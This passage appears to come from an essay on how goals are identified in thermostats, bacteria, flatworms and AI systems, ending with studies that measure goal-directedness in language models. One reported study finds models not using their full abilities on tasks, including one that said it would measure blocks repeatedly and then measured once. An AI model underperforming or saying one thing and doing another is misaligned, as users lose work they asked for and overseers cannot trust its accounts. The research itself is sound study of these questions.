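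Baltieri and colleagues used the internal model principle to prove a related result, that a controller with an internal model in that principle's sense can also be interpreted as a reasoner. For example, when the dial is at 20 °C and the heating has settled at 15 degrees of warming, its state can stand for the belief that the unheated room would be at 5 °C. But these beliefs never respond to observations, because under perfect regulation the controller runs by itself. The result also requires that the controller can fully observe what it controls. Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers agents with limited senses whose beliefs do respond to evidence, but it doesn't require the agent's states to reveal any minimum amount about the world.

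### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) obtained a more substantial model by considering more capable agents in *General agents contain world models*. Their agents receive a goal as input and can pursue many goals, including sequences of subgoals and choices between sequences. A goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another state.

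They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully, and the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. It chooses without randomness, and for every goal up to depth *n* its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and noting which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7, and an experimenter who does not know this tells the robot either to press a red button and then open the door on at most *m* of ten pushes, or to press a green button and then open it on more than *m*. An optimal robot presses green when *m* is 6, because the probability of more than six successes is 0.65, and red when *m* is 7, because the probability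 of more than seven is only 0.38. From this switch, the experimenter can work out, without watching any pushes, that the probability of a push opening the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74. If the goals involved 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

For agents that are less than optimal, the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

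If *P* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the estimate is within 0.22 at the same depth and within 0.022 if *n* is 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. When *P* is 0.001, the error for the first agent could be nearly five times *P*, so an agent can do well without having learned how likely such events are.

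The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind place no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for the next step, and very different probabilities can make the same action best.

They also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agent learned to achieve deeper goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption about success, so the method may work more widely than the proof guarantees, though the test environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general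 agents and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that such an agent must have acquired the information in a world model. The theorem does not show that any part of the agent represents the probabilities, or that the agent predicts anything before it acts, because a complete list of the best first move for every goal would also satisfy it. Someone who could always say which of two routes was shorter would give a surveyor enough information to draw a rough map, even without ever having seen a map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show how an agent uses the model.

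### Simple controllers and the place of the goal

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing its surroundings does not need to store a description of them. One of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, for example, has a light sensor on each side, each wired to the motor of the opposite wheel. When a lamp is on its left, the right wheel turns faster, so the vehicle steers towards the lamp without predicting where the lamp will be.

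A thermostat can work equally well in a draughty cottage and an insulated flat without adjustment. Because its rule is the same in both, the rule cannot contain information about which building the thermostat is in. It depends only on the general fact that running the boiler makes a room warmer. Richens and colleagues' agents, by contrast, need policies that suit their particular environment. If the stiff door opened on only 30 per cent of pushes, a robot with the same policy would press the wrong button for many of its goals.

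The theorems are therefore compatible with the success of simple controllers. A controller needs very little knowledge of the world if it has a single goal that it can approach by correcting the present error. It must contain a generator of a changing disturbance to cancel that kind of disturbance exactly, though many controllers can tolerate a small error instead. An agent that must choose among long sequences of actions for many different goals needs far more information about what its actions do.

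None of this information represents the goal. A map of a town's roads doesn't specify a destination, and a thermostat's dial sets a target temperature without describing the building. Virgo and colleagues use one function for what an agent believes about its environment and another for what it wants. Richens and colleagues take the goal as given. They point out that someone who knows an agent's policy and goals can work out its world model, while someone who knows the policy and world model can try to work out the goals.

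A single internal quantity can depend on both the goal and the disturbance. In the integral controller, the heating settles at the dial setting minus the temperature the room would have without heating. Heating of 15 degrees could result from a setting of 20 °C when the unheated room would be at 5 °C, or a setting of 22 °C when it would be at 7 °C. An investigator who found this quantity inside an unfamiliar machine could not work out the goal or the disturbance from its value alone. She would have to change the setting and the weather separately.

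## Identifying goals in living systems

An organism has no dial that shows its goal, so biologists have to find out by experiment what, if anything, serves as its goal representation, sensor and comparator. They can often show that an organism senses something and that its behaviour depends on what it senses. Showing that an internal state represents the goal is much harder, and accounts of animals and cells often assume that one does.

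### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that point it in a random direction. The cell is too small to compare the concentrations of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time as it swims (Endres, 2026, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*). When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is rising, the cell tumbles less often. Its runs up the gradient therefore last longer than its runs down, and it drifts towards higher concentrations. Biologists call this movement *chemotaxis*.

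Receptors on the cell's surface control the activity of CheA, a kinase inside the cell that triggers tumbles. Attractant lowers this activity. If an experimenter raises the attractant concentration everywhere at once, the cell tumbles less for a while and then returns to its earlier rate, although the attractant is still there. This return is called *adaptation*, and it keeps the cell sensitive to further changes over a wide range of concentrations.

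Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism for it. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors at a constant rate *V*R. Another removes them, but only from active receptors, at a rate that rises with the activity *A* towards a maximum *V*B. The tags make receptors more active. In a simplified version of the model, the number of tagged receptors changes at the rate

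*V*R − *V*B *A*/(*K* + *A*)

where *K* is the activity at which the second enzyme works at half its maximum rate. Tagging and untagging balance when

*A* = *K V*R/(*V*B − *V*R)

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so the activity returns to the same value at every concentration. Suppose *K* is 10, *V*R is 1 and *V*B is 3, in arbitrary units. The resting activity is then 5. If added attractant lowers it to 3, the second enzyme removes only 0.69 tags for each tag the first enzyme adds. Tags build up, and the activity rises back to 5.

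Earlier models had relied on finely tuned reaction rates. When Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved every parameter of a fuller model, over 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Alon, Surette and colleagues then varied the amounts of the proteins in real bacteria. The cells' resting behaviour and the time they took to adapt changed a great deal, but the precision of their adaptation did not.

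Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that the model contains integral control, with the tags storing the accumulated corrections. They also argued that any mechanism that adapts perfectly despite such variation must use some form of integral control.

### Whether the set point is the goal

The resting activity looks like a reference signal. Barkai and Leibler write that the system's activity is continuously compared with it, and a cell could change it by making more of the tagging enzyme. In the example above, raising *V*R from 1 to 1.5 moves the resting activity from 5 to 10, and the cell still adapts exactly. If a reference represents the value at which the error disappears, this loop arguably meets Adams's conditions about as well as a thermostat does.

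However, the loop's goal would be a level of kinase activity, which is a poor candidate for the goal of swimming. A cell in a uniform solution settles at the same activity whether attractant is plentiful or scarce, so it can reach the set point without going anywhere. While a cell climbs a gradient, its activity stays below the set point. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, similarly note that a navigating cell's own behaviour can keep the pathway away from its resting state. Genetically identical cells also differ considerably in their resting tumbling rates. If those rates were their goals, sister cells climbing the same gradient would be pursuing different goals.

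The loop makes more sense as part of the cell's sensor. Like the integral heating loop in steadily cooling weather, it lags behind a changing disturbance by an amount proportional to the rate of change. This lag is a fault in a heating system, but it is useful to the bacterium because its size indicates how fast the concentration is rising. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests viewing perfect adaptation as a consequence of how the cell senses change.

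A larger loop includes the water around the cell. Swimming changes the attractant concentration around the cell, the concentration changes the kinase's activity, and the activity changes the swimming. This loop tends to bring the cell to higher concentrations, but nobody has identified anything in it that represents a high concentration. The direction of the response is the nearest thing to a goal setting, because the cell would swim away from attractant if attractant raised the kinase's activity instead of lowering it. But that direction is built into how the receptors work, and the cell does not compare it with anything, so calling it a representation is as doubtful as it was for the fixed linkage in Watt's governor. *E. coli* therefore seems to be implicitly goal-directed at most.

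### How much information the cell gathers

The evidence for the cell's information about its surroundings is much stronger. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information the kinase's activity carries about how fast the attractant concentration is changing. The loop makes this difficult, because a cell's movements change the concentration it meets and so would carry information about those changes even if the cell could not sense them. They therefore used transfer entropy, and measured the kinase in cells stuck to glass so that swimming could not affect the concentration. In 442 of these cells, they recorded the kinase's response when they raised and lowered the concentration by 10 per cent. They also recorded its random fluctuations in 262 cells at a constant concentration, and tracked free-swimming cells to find out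 what changes a cell normally meets. Changing the concentration around a fixed cell is an intervention, so the experiment also shows that the kinase depends causally on the attractant.

These measurements imply that a typical cell gathers about 0.009 bits a second in a gradient where the concentration rises by 22 per cent over a millimetre. Knowing for certain whether the concentration is rising or falling would take about one bit for each run. For comparison, a sensor that picked the right direction 56 per cent of the time would supply about 0.01 bits.

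Mattingly and colleagues derived a limit on how fast a cell can climb with a given amount of information. If *v* is its average speed up the gradient, *v*₀ its swimming speed and *I* its information rate in bits per second, then

*v*/*v*₀ ≤ *F* √(*I* ln 2/(12*D*))

Here *D* measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course, and *F* depends on how often the cell tumbles and how far each tumble turns it. *F* cannot exceed 1 and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times as much information to double its maximum climbing speed.

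In the gradient described above, the limit on climbing speed is a little under 6 per cent of the swimming speed. Real cells climbed at about 3.8 per cent, or 0.9 micrometres a second. Across all the gradients tested, they reached about 66 per cent of the limit set by their information. Most of the relevant information in the kinase must therefore reach the motors and affect the swimming.

In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that in shallow gradients the kinase carries only about a hundredth of the information that the arriving molecules provide, mostly because of noise inside the cell. This contradicts Howard Berg and Edward Purcell's 1977 argument that bacteria sense almost as accurately as the random arrival of molecules allows. Endres replies to Mattingly and colleagues that the cells may not need more information. In simulations,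 an ideal cell that used all the information in the arriving molecules climbed the gradient only a few times faster.

These studies assume what the goal is. Mattingly and colleagues (2021) state that the goal of chemotaxis is to climb gradients, and measure performance by climbing speed. Endres mentions another possibility, that noise produces occasional very long runs, which help cells explore a patchy environment but make climbing less precise. Efficient climbing is good evidence that climbing matters to bacteria, but measuring efficiency cannot show whether the goal is climbing alone or a mixture of climbing and exploring.

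### Goals and evolutionary functions

In the 2021 experiments, *E. coli* climbed a gradient of the attractant α-methyl-aspartate, a relative of aspartate that the cells cannot use as food. If reaching food is the evolutionary function of chemotaxis, then the cells' behaviour can bring about an outcome without providing the benefit for which it evolved.

Larry Wright drew the same distinction with his light-following plankton. *Goal attributions in biology* suggests that their movements protect them from predators rather than securing oxygen, and it also narrows Wright's conclusion. Okasha accepts that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal, but he is less convinced that the function can be a later effect of reaching the goal, as Wright claims. If a swallow flies south to reach a warm climate, and the warm climate keeps it alive, then reaching the warm climate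 is also beneficial and could be called the function of the flight as well as its goal. Choosing one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

The correction may make the plankton a weaker example than Wright thought. Oxygen varies with sunlight, so in his version the light is only a cue. But if the predators hunt by sight, dim light itself protects the plankton. Avoiding predators would then be a later effect of reaching the goal, and by Okasha's argument the goal and the function need not differ. The bacterium is a clearer example of a goal that differs from its function, because α-methyl-aspartate does not feed it.

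Functions also apply more widely than goals. Okasha points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A behaviour's goal can usually be restated as a goal of the whole organism, as with the swallow, but a function can't always be restated as a function of the whole organism.

Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton respond to light, but a response alone does not show that they have a reference signal for it. An animal with a preferred light intensity would keep its depth only while the light there matched the preference. An animal that responded only to changes, as *E. coli* does, could also follow the light down in the morning and up in the evening. To tell them apart, an experimenter could brighten the water and then hold the light steady. An animal with a preference would keep swimming until it found the old intensity, while one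 that responded only to changes would settle at the new one. Only the first result would support the claim that something inside the plankton stands for a particular intensity.

### Flatworms with two heads

Planarian flatworms offer striking evidence for a stored goal. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, biologists have recorded almost every conceivable way of cutting up a planarian, and most of the pieces grow into complete worms. Pieces missing a head or tail grow one. The cells must therefore respond to what is missing. Regeneration shows plasticity because very different fragments end up with the same anatomy.

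The cells maintain a voltage across their membranes, and channels called gap junctions let electrical signals and small molecules pass between neighbours. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* reports that Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to control the head-to-tail axis of regenerating fragments in the 1940s and 1950s. More recent experiments use drugs. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how Oviedo and colleagues briefly blocked the gap junctions of regenerating *Dugesia japonica* and obtained worms with a head at each end. When they cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces again grew two heads, and the same happened in later rounds of cutting.

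The drug was no longer present to cause this. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* notes that octanol, a common gap-junction blocker, is undetectable after a few hours of washing and leaves the worms' gene sequences unchanged. Changing the voltage directly also changes the result. In *Dugesia japonica*, a drug that made cells less strongly polarised produced worms with two heads, and one that made cells more strongly polarised produced worms with no head. These interventions show that the outcome depends causally on the tissue's electrical state.

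The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues conclude that the tissue stores a target body plan. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* argues that many tissues besides the brain can record past events in lasting changes to their electrical circuits. The best evidence comes from a 2017 study by Durant, Levin and colleagues, who treated trunk fragments of worms with octanol. About a quarter of the fragments grew two heads, while most of the others grew into ordinary one-headed worms. When the researchers cut the ordinary-looking worms again in plain water, about the same proportion of the new worms had two heads. The ordinary-looking worms had an altered voltage pattern despite their normal anatomy, and correcting the voltage made later fragments regrow normally.

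This result counts against a simple explanation that needs no stored target. Planarian tissue contains graded chemical signals that help distinguish head from tail. In a two-headed worm, both ends may have head signals, so each wound in a middle piece could grow a head by following its local signals. The only memory involved would then be the worm's abnormal anatomy. But this explanation does not account for a worm with normal anatomy whose fragments grow two heads.

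An explanation based on a switch fits better. Some networks of cells can settle in more than one stable state, and a brief disturbance can move them from one to another. The new state would last after the drug had gone and would affect every later regeneration without representing a body plan. The proportion of two-headed worms seems to favour this explanation. A tissue that had stored "two heads" as its target should produce two heads nearly every time, while a tissue left near the boundary between two states might well do so in a quarter of cases. Defenders of Levin's view can reply that the stored target has itself become ambiguous, but such a target adds little to a description of the switch.

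The known range of outcomes is also narrow. A thermostat can be set to bring a room to temperatures it has never had, whereas electrical treatments have produced one head, two heads or none. In the species *Girardia dorotocephala*, octanol also produced heads shaped like those of other flatworms, but within several weeks the worms remodelled them into their own species' shape. This correction of a finished head would be expected if something else in the worm specifies the head's normal shape, or if that shape is the most stable one.

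Better evidence for a target would come from changing the electrical pattern, predicting the new anatomy in detail, and checking that the tissue restores this anatomy after injury. An experimenter would also need to give the cells false information about the body they already have, as a candle near a thermostat gives it false information about the room. If the worm then grew the wrong parts expected from that false information, this would support the idea that it compares its present anatomy with a target. The experiments so far show that regeneration depends on an electrical state that can outlast the treatment, but it is still an assumption that this state represents a body plan.

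### Goals in external fields

The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea argued in 2021 that the source of an organism's direction usually lies outside it. A bacterium, for example, swims inside a chemical gradient much larger than itself. The gradient guides the bacterium wherever a tumble or a current takes it, which explains both persistence and plasticity. They accept that the cell needs internal machinery to respond to the gradient but do not think this machinery has to contain the goal.

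This account fits chemotaxis well, because no one has found an internal state that represents high concentration. It also fits the cells of a regenerating flatworm, which receive electrical and chemical signals from the surrounding tissue. A state of the whole worm is external to each cell but internal to the worm, so Adams and the field theorists could be describing the same process at different scales.

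But a field does not determine what a system will do in it. The same gradient would guide a normal bacterium up it and one with a reversed response down it. Two thermostats on the same wall, one set to 17 °C and the other to 20 °C, respond differently to the same air. The field account can explain how a system finds its way, but the two systems in each pair behave differently because of differences inside them.

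### Goals in self-maintenance

Matteo Mossio and colleagues locate goals in the organisation of living things. Every part of an organism depends on the others and helps to keep them going. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, the liver, lungs and veins need the heart to pump blood, and the heart needs them. On this view, pumping is the heart's function because the organisation that maintains the heart depends on this pumping, and the organism's goal is its own continued existence. Nothing has to represent this goal, and it does not depend on evolutionary history.

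A thermostat does not maintain itself, so it has a goal only on Adams's account. A bacterium's chemotaxis helps to feed it, so it has a goal on the organisational account, but it may not have one on Adams's account because it may have no internal state that represents a goal. The organisational account has more trouble with behaviour that leads to an animal's death. Many salmon die soon after spawning, and swimming upstream does not help them to survive. Supporters can treat parents and offspring as parts of one organisation that lasts across generations, but this makes it less clear whose goal the swimming serves.

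Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea to behaviour, taking as their unit a web of mutually supporting habits instead of a body's metabolism. They describe goals as transient attractors, but they don't simply equate goals with the states in which systems end up, because then no system could fail and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore require more than compensation for disturbances and alternative routes. The behaviour must also start in relation to the goal, and its outcome must affect what the animal does next. After success the animal moves on to something else, and after failure it tries again, adjusts what it does or gives up. *E. coli* would probably not qualify, since it has no condition that counts as success and no other strategy to try.

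An error that infants make between about eight and twelve months illustrates this account. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. More trials at A make the error more likely. Infants who stand for the trials at B do significantly better than those who sit, and infants seldom make the mistake if they only have to look. A false belief that the toy was at A should affect looking and reaching alike, so these results suggest that the habit of reaching at least partly causes the error.

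Barandiaran and Rama argue that the infant's movements no longer serve her goal of getting the toy, and that neither the goal nor the movements need to be explicitly encoded. The evidence supports their description of the movements better than their claim about the goal. An infant could represent the toy as what she wants while a habit sends her hand to the wrong place. Researchers could test whether the reaching depends on wanting the toy by devaluing it, as psychologists do with food for rats. If infants who had tired of the toy still reached for A, the reaching would not depend on wanting it.

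Barandiaran and Rama also consider a bird migrating to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. They say the site can still attract the bird although it can no longer meet the bird's needs. The place still exists, so landmarks along the way could guide the bird there, as the field account would predict. But suppose the sea had covered the site and the landmarks, and the bird still flew to where the site used to be. Something in the present would have to distinguish that place from the rest of the sea. If the earth's magnetic field marks it, the bird must also be set to seek that magnetic value rather than another. Such an internal setting is very close to what Adams meant by a goal representation.

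## Identifying goals in artificial systems

Researchers can rerun an artificial system under identical conditions and read or change any number inside it, which nobody can do with a salmon or a flatworm. Large neural networks are still hard to interpret, because billions of numbers may affect a single action and none is labelled. Some researchers therefore try to detect goals from behaviour alone, while others look for goal representations inside the network.

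### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that the goal helps an observer to predict what the system does. The observer expresses a candidate goal as a utility function and works out how a system pursuing it would behave. Since such a system might be competent or clumsy, the observer considers every level of competence, and assumes that at each level the system's choices are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the predicted probability of choosing option *d* in situation *s* is

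*p*(*d*|*s*) = exp(*βu*(*d*,*s*)) / Σ exp(*βu*(*d*′,*s*))

where *u*(*d*,*s*) is the expected utility of the option, the sum runs over all the options, and *β* measures competence. When *β* is zero the choice is random, and when *β* is very large the system almost always picks the best option. The score compares the most accurate of these predictions with a random guess among the *n* options:

MEG = max E[log *p*(*d*|*s*) − log(1/*n*)]

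Here E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over all values of *β*. If the system makes several decisions, the observer adds up the terms for each.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. With *β* = ln 2, the predicted probability of approaching the cheese is 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average logarithm of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always approached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1. In this example they equal the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move.

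Like mutual information, the measure ignores the direction of the relationship. A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, with a negative *β*. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who finds this odd can give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance.

When the observer has no particular goal in mind, the measure uses whichever utility function in a family best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure with and without a specified goal on a simulated agent in a four-by-ten grid, with a reward in one corner and a cliff along the top row. Both scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. They then enlarged the rewarded area and gave the agent the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell as the area grew, because an agent is more likely to reach a large area by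 accident. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher. The agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so the goal of reaching only those squares predicted its route better than the true reward did.

The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can be narrower than the one its designers gave it. At the extreme, any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would be uninformative. The observer can avoid this problem by defining goals over the results of actions rather than the actions.

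### Allowing for ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want cheese as much as any other mouse and still score badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate motivation from ability. They defined goal-directedness as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*c − *R*₀)

where *R* is the system's average performance on a task, *R*₀ is the performance of random actions, and *R*c is what the system could achieve by using its abilities fully. A system that does its best scores 1 even if its best is poor.

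In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent. With four blocks, random choices would give an average height of 15 cm and perfect choices 17 cm. If a model's measuring ability would let it reach 16.8 cm but it reached 16.35 cm, it would score (16.35 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.75. To estimate *R*c, Everitt and colleagues asked each model to report the height of a block, recorded its errors, and simulated towers chosen with errors of that size.

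"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. The tests scored how fully each model used its abilities toward a given goal, and most did not use them fully. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed block heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

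These results depend on the assumption that a short subtask reveals a model's full ability. A model might also have a goal that competes with the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurement. The score does not show whether a model that stops after one measurement is weakly directed towards a tall tower or strongly directed towards a short answer.

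### Empty mazes and unavoidable outcomes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures fail in several kinds of case. In one, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so the search is indistinguishable from random wandering. In another, the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every path leads to the same result, so random behaviour is again as good as any other.

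The maximum entropy measure gives zero in both cases. If every option has the same expected utility, the formula predicts random choice at every value of *β*, so it never does better than a random guess. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every possible behaviour in the empty maze then gets the same score, so a score of zero does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence and accept that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goals. An experimenter could look for evidence by putting cheese in the maze on other days. That would not help if the mouse wanted something that could never exist, a case that Braithwaite's and Nagel's definitions also failed to handle.

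Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach might handle these cases, because it accounts for how well the agent could have done. But when nothing the agent does affects the result, its best possible performance equals random performance. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, so the measure is undefined and should not be used in such cases.

A more persistent difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or only to have it. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. Experiments can settle some of these questions. If the mouse goes just as readily to a different piece of cheese, it was not after the original piece in particular. But an observer can always add conditions that no experiment has yet tested. The simulated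 agent that headed for the nearest squares also shows that a search for the best-fitting goal can favour conditions nobody intended.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests a way to narrow down a system's possible goals. It argues that goals combine with each other and with knowledge of the world. A person who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured. If a system's goals have parts of this kind, an experimenter can change one part and predict how the system's behaviour should change in untested situations. A description of the goal whose predictions kept proving correct would be better supported than one that fitted only the original behaviour.

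Interacting agents cause a different problem. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in a grid, where each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. If each decision depends on the other, the causal graph contains a cycle, and the usual method of multiplying the probabilities along the graph no longer works. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An observer could fix one mouse's decision rule, treat that mouse as part of the environment and score the other. This works until the first mouse adapts. If one mouse moves away from the cheese to mislead its rival, scoring that move alone will count against the goal of reaching the cheese, even though that goal explains the move.

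### When the goal is already known

Someone who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an observer can see how much utility an AI system obtains. They also assume that the system maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where it is observed.

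In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B so that as many patients as possible do well. Two-fifths of patients naturally have good blood pressure. Overall, 40 per cent of patients do well on A and 60 per cent on B, so the AI prefers B. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The data do not show how the other three-fifths would respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good. On one model that fits all the data, 20 per cent of patients would then do well on A and 80 per cent on B. On another, 80 per cent would do well on A and 40 per cent on B. An observer who does not know which model the AI has learned cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

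Bellot and colleagues' bounds imply that the share of patients who do well on B minus the share who do well on A must be between −0.4 and +0.8 in any model that fits the data. This range is 1.2 wide, twice the proportion of patients whose blood pressure was not already good. If 90 per cent of patients had started with good blood pressure, the range would be only 0.2 wide, and the observer could often rule out one of the treatments.

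These limits apply to inferring the system's beliefs, because Bellot and colleagues take its utility as given. Inferring the goal as well is harder. If the AI switched to treatment A for patients on the drug, it might believe the second model, or it might believe the first and have a goal other than helping patients. Looking inside the system could help distinguish these possibilities.

### Reading a language model's map

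In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour and examined the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square. It was instructed to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time and saw the updated grid after each. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open spaces to mazes.

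The model chose a best move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids and 79 per cent in the largest. In open grids of any size it never made a wrong move, but in the densest mazes it was right only two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the grids equally difficult. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. The model therefore seems to have been responding to the position of the goal relative to the walls and itself rather than favouring a particular corner or direction, which is evidence of plasticity.

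Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door to open, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The prompt may also be partly responsible, because it explains at length how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the experiment with an unexplained key, or with a useless object that rarely matters in games, would help separate the two influences.

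Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Their main probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It was better at locating the goal than at locating the walls, though it tended to mark neighbouring squares as the goal too. Even in the largest grids, the goal's predicted position was on average less than two squares from its actual one.

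Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the map decoded by the probe. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which they take as a sign that many errors came from an imprecise internal map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But overall, 87 per cent of moves fitted the real grid and 82.5 per cent fitted the decoded map, and most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. The real grid is in the model's prompt at every step, so the model may not rely much on the information the probe decoded.

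Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. After the model had written out its reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in at most 7 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do so about once in a thousand cases, but this is a weak baseline because a route through a grid often continues in the same direction. The results are good evidence that the model represents its next move, but only modest evidence that it represents a longer plan. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 per cent, possibly because information about what to do next had replaced information about the grid.

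### Readable states and causes

A probe can find information that the network never uses, just as the dial position of a disconnected thermostat can match the temperature of the room. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. They used pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves. Copying activations at a single layer did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers together changed it. In a control test with grids that required the same move, patching left all 144 choices unchanged, so the procedure had not simply disrupted the model.

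The probe could decode the map, but neither this result nor any other shows that the states it reads cause the model's moves. Replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing all of them just before the answer may transfer a decision the network has already made. The useful information could also be spread across layers, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, and a single-layer edit would then be too weak to matter.

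It is also unclear whether the decoded "goal location" represents a goal in Adams's sense. The probe decodes the location of the goal square just as it decodes the locations of the walls, so the representation could be purely descriptive. The square is a goal because the model is instructed to go there. To test this, an experimenter could keep the same grid and tell the model to avoid that square or go to another one. If the state still marked the original square, it would be describing the grid, whereas a state that changed to mark the new destination would be a better candidate for a goal representation.

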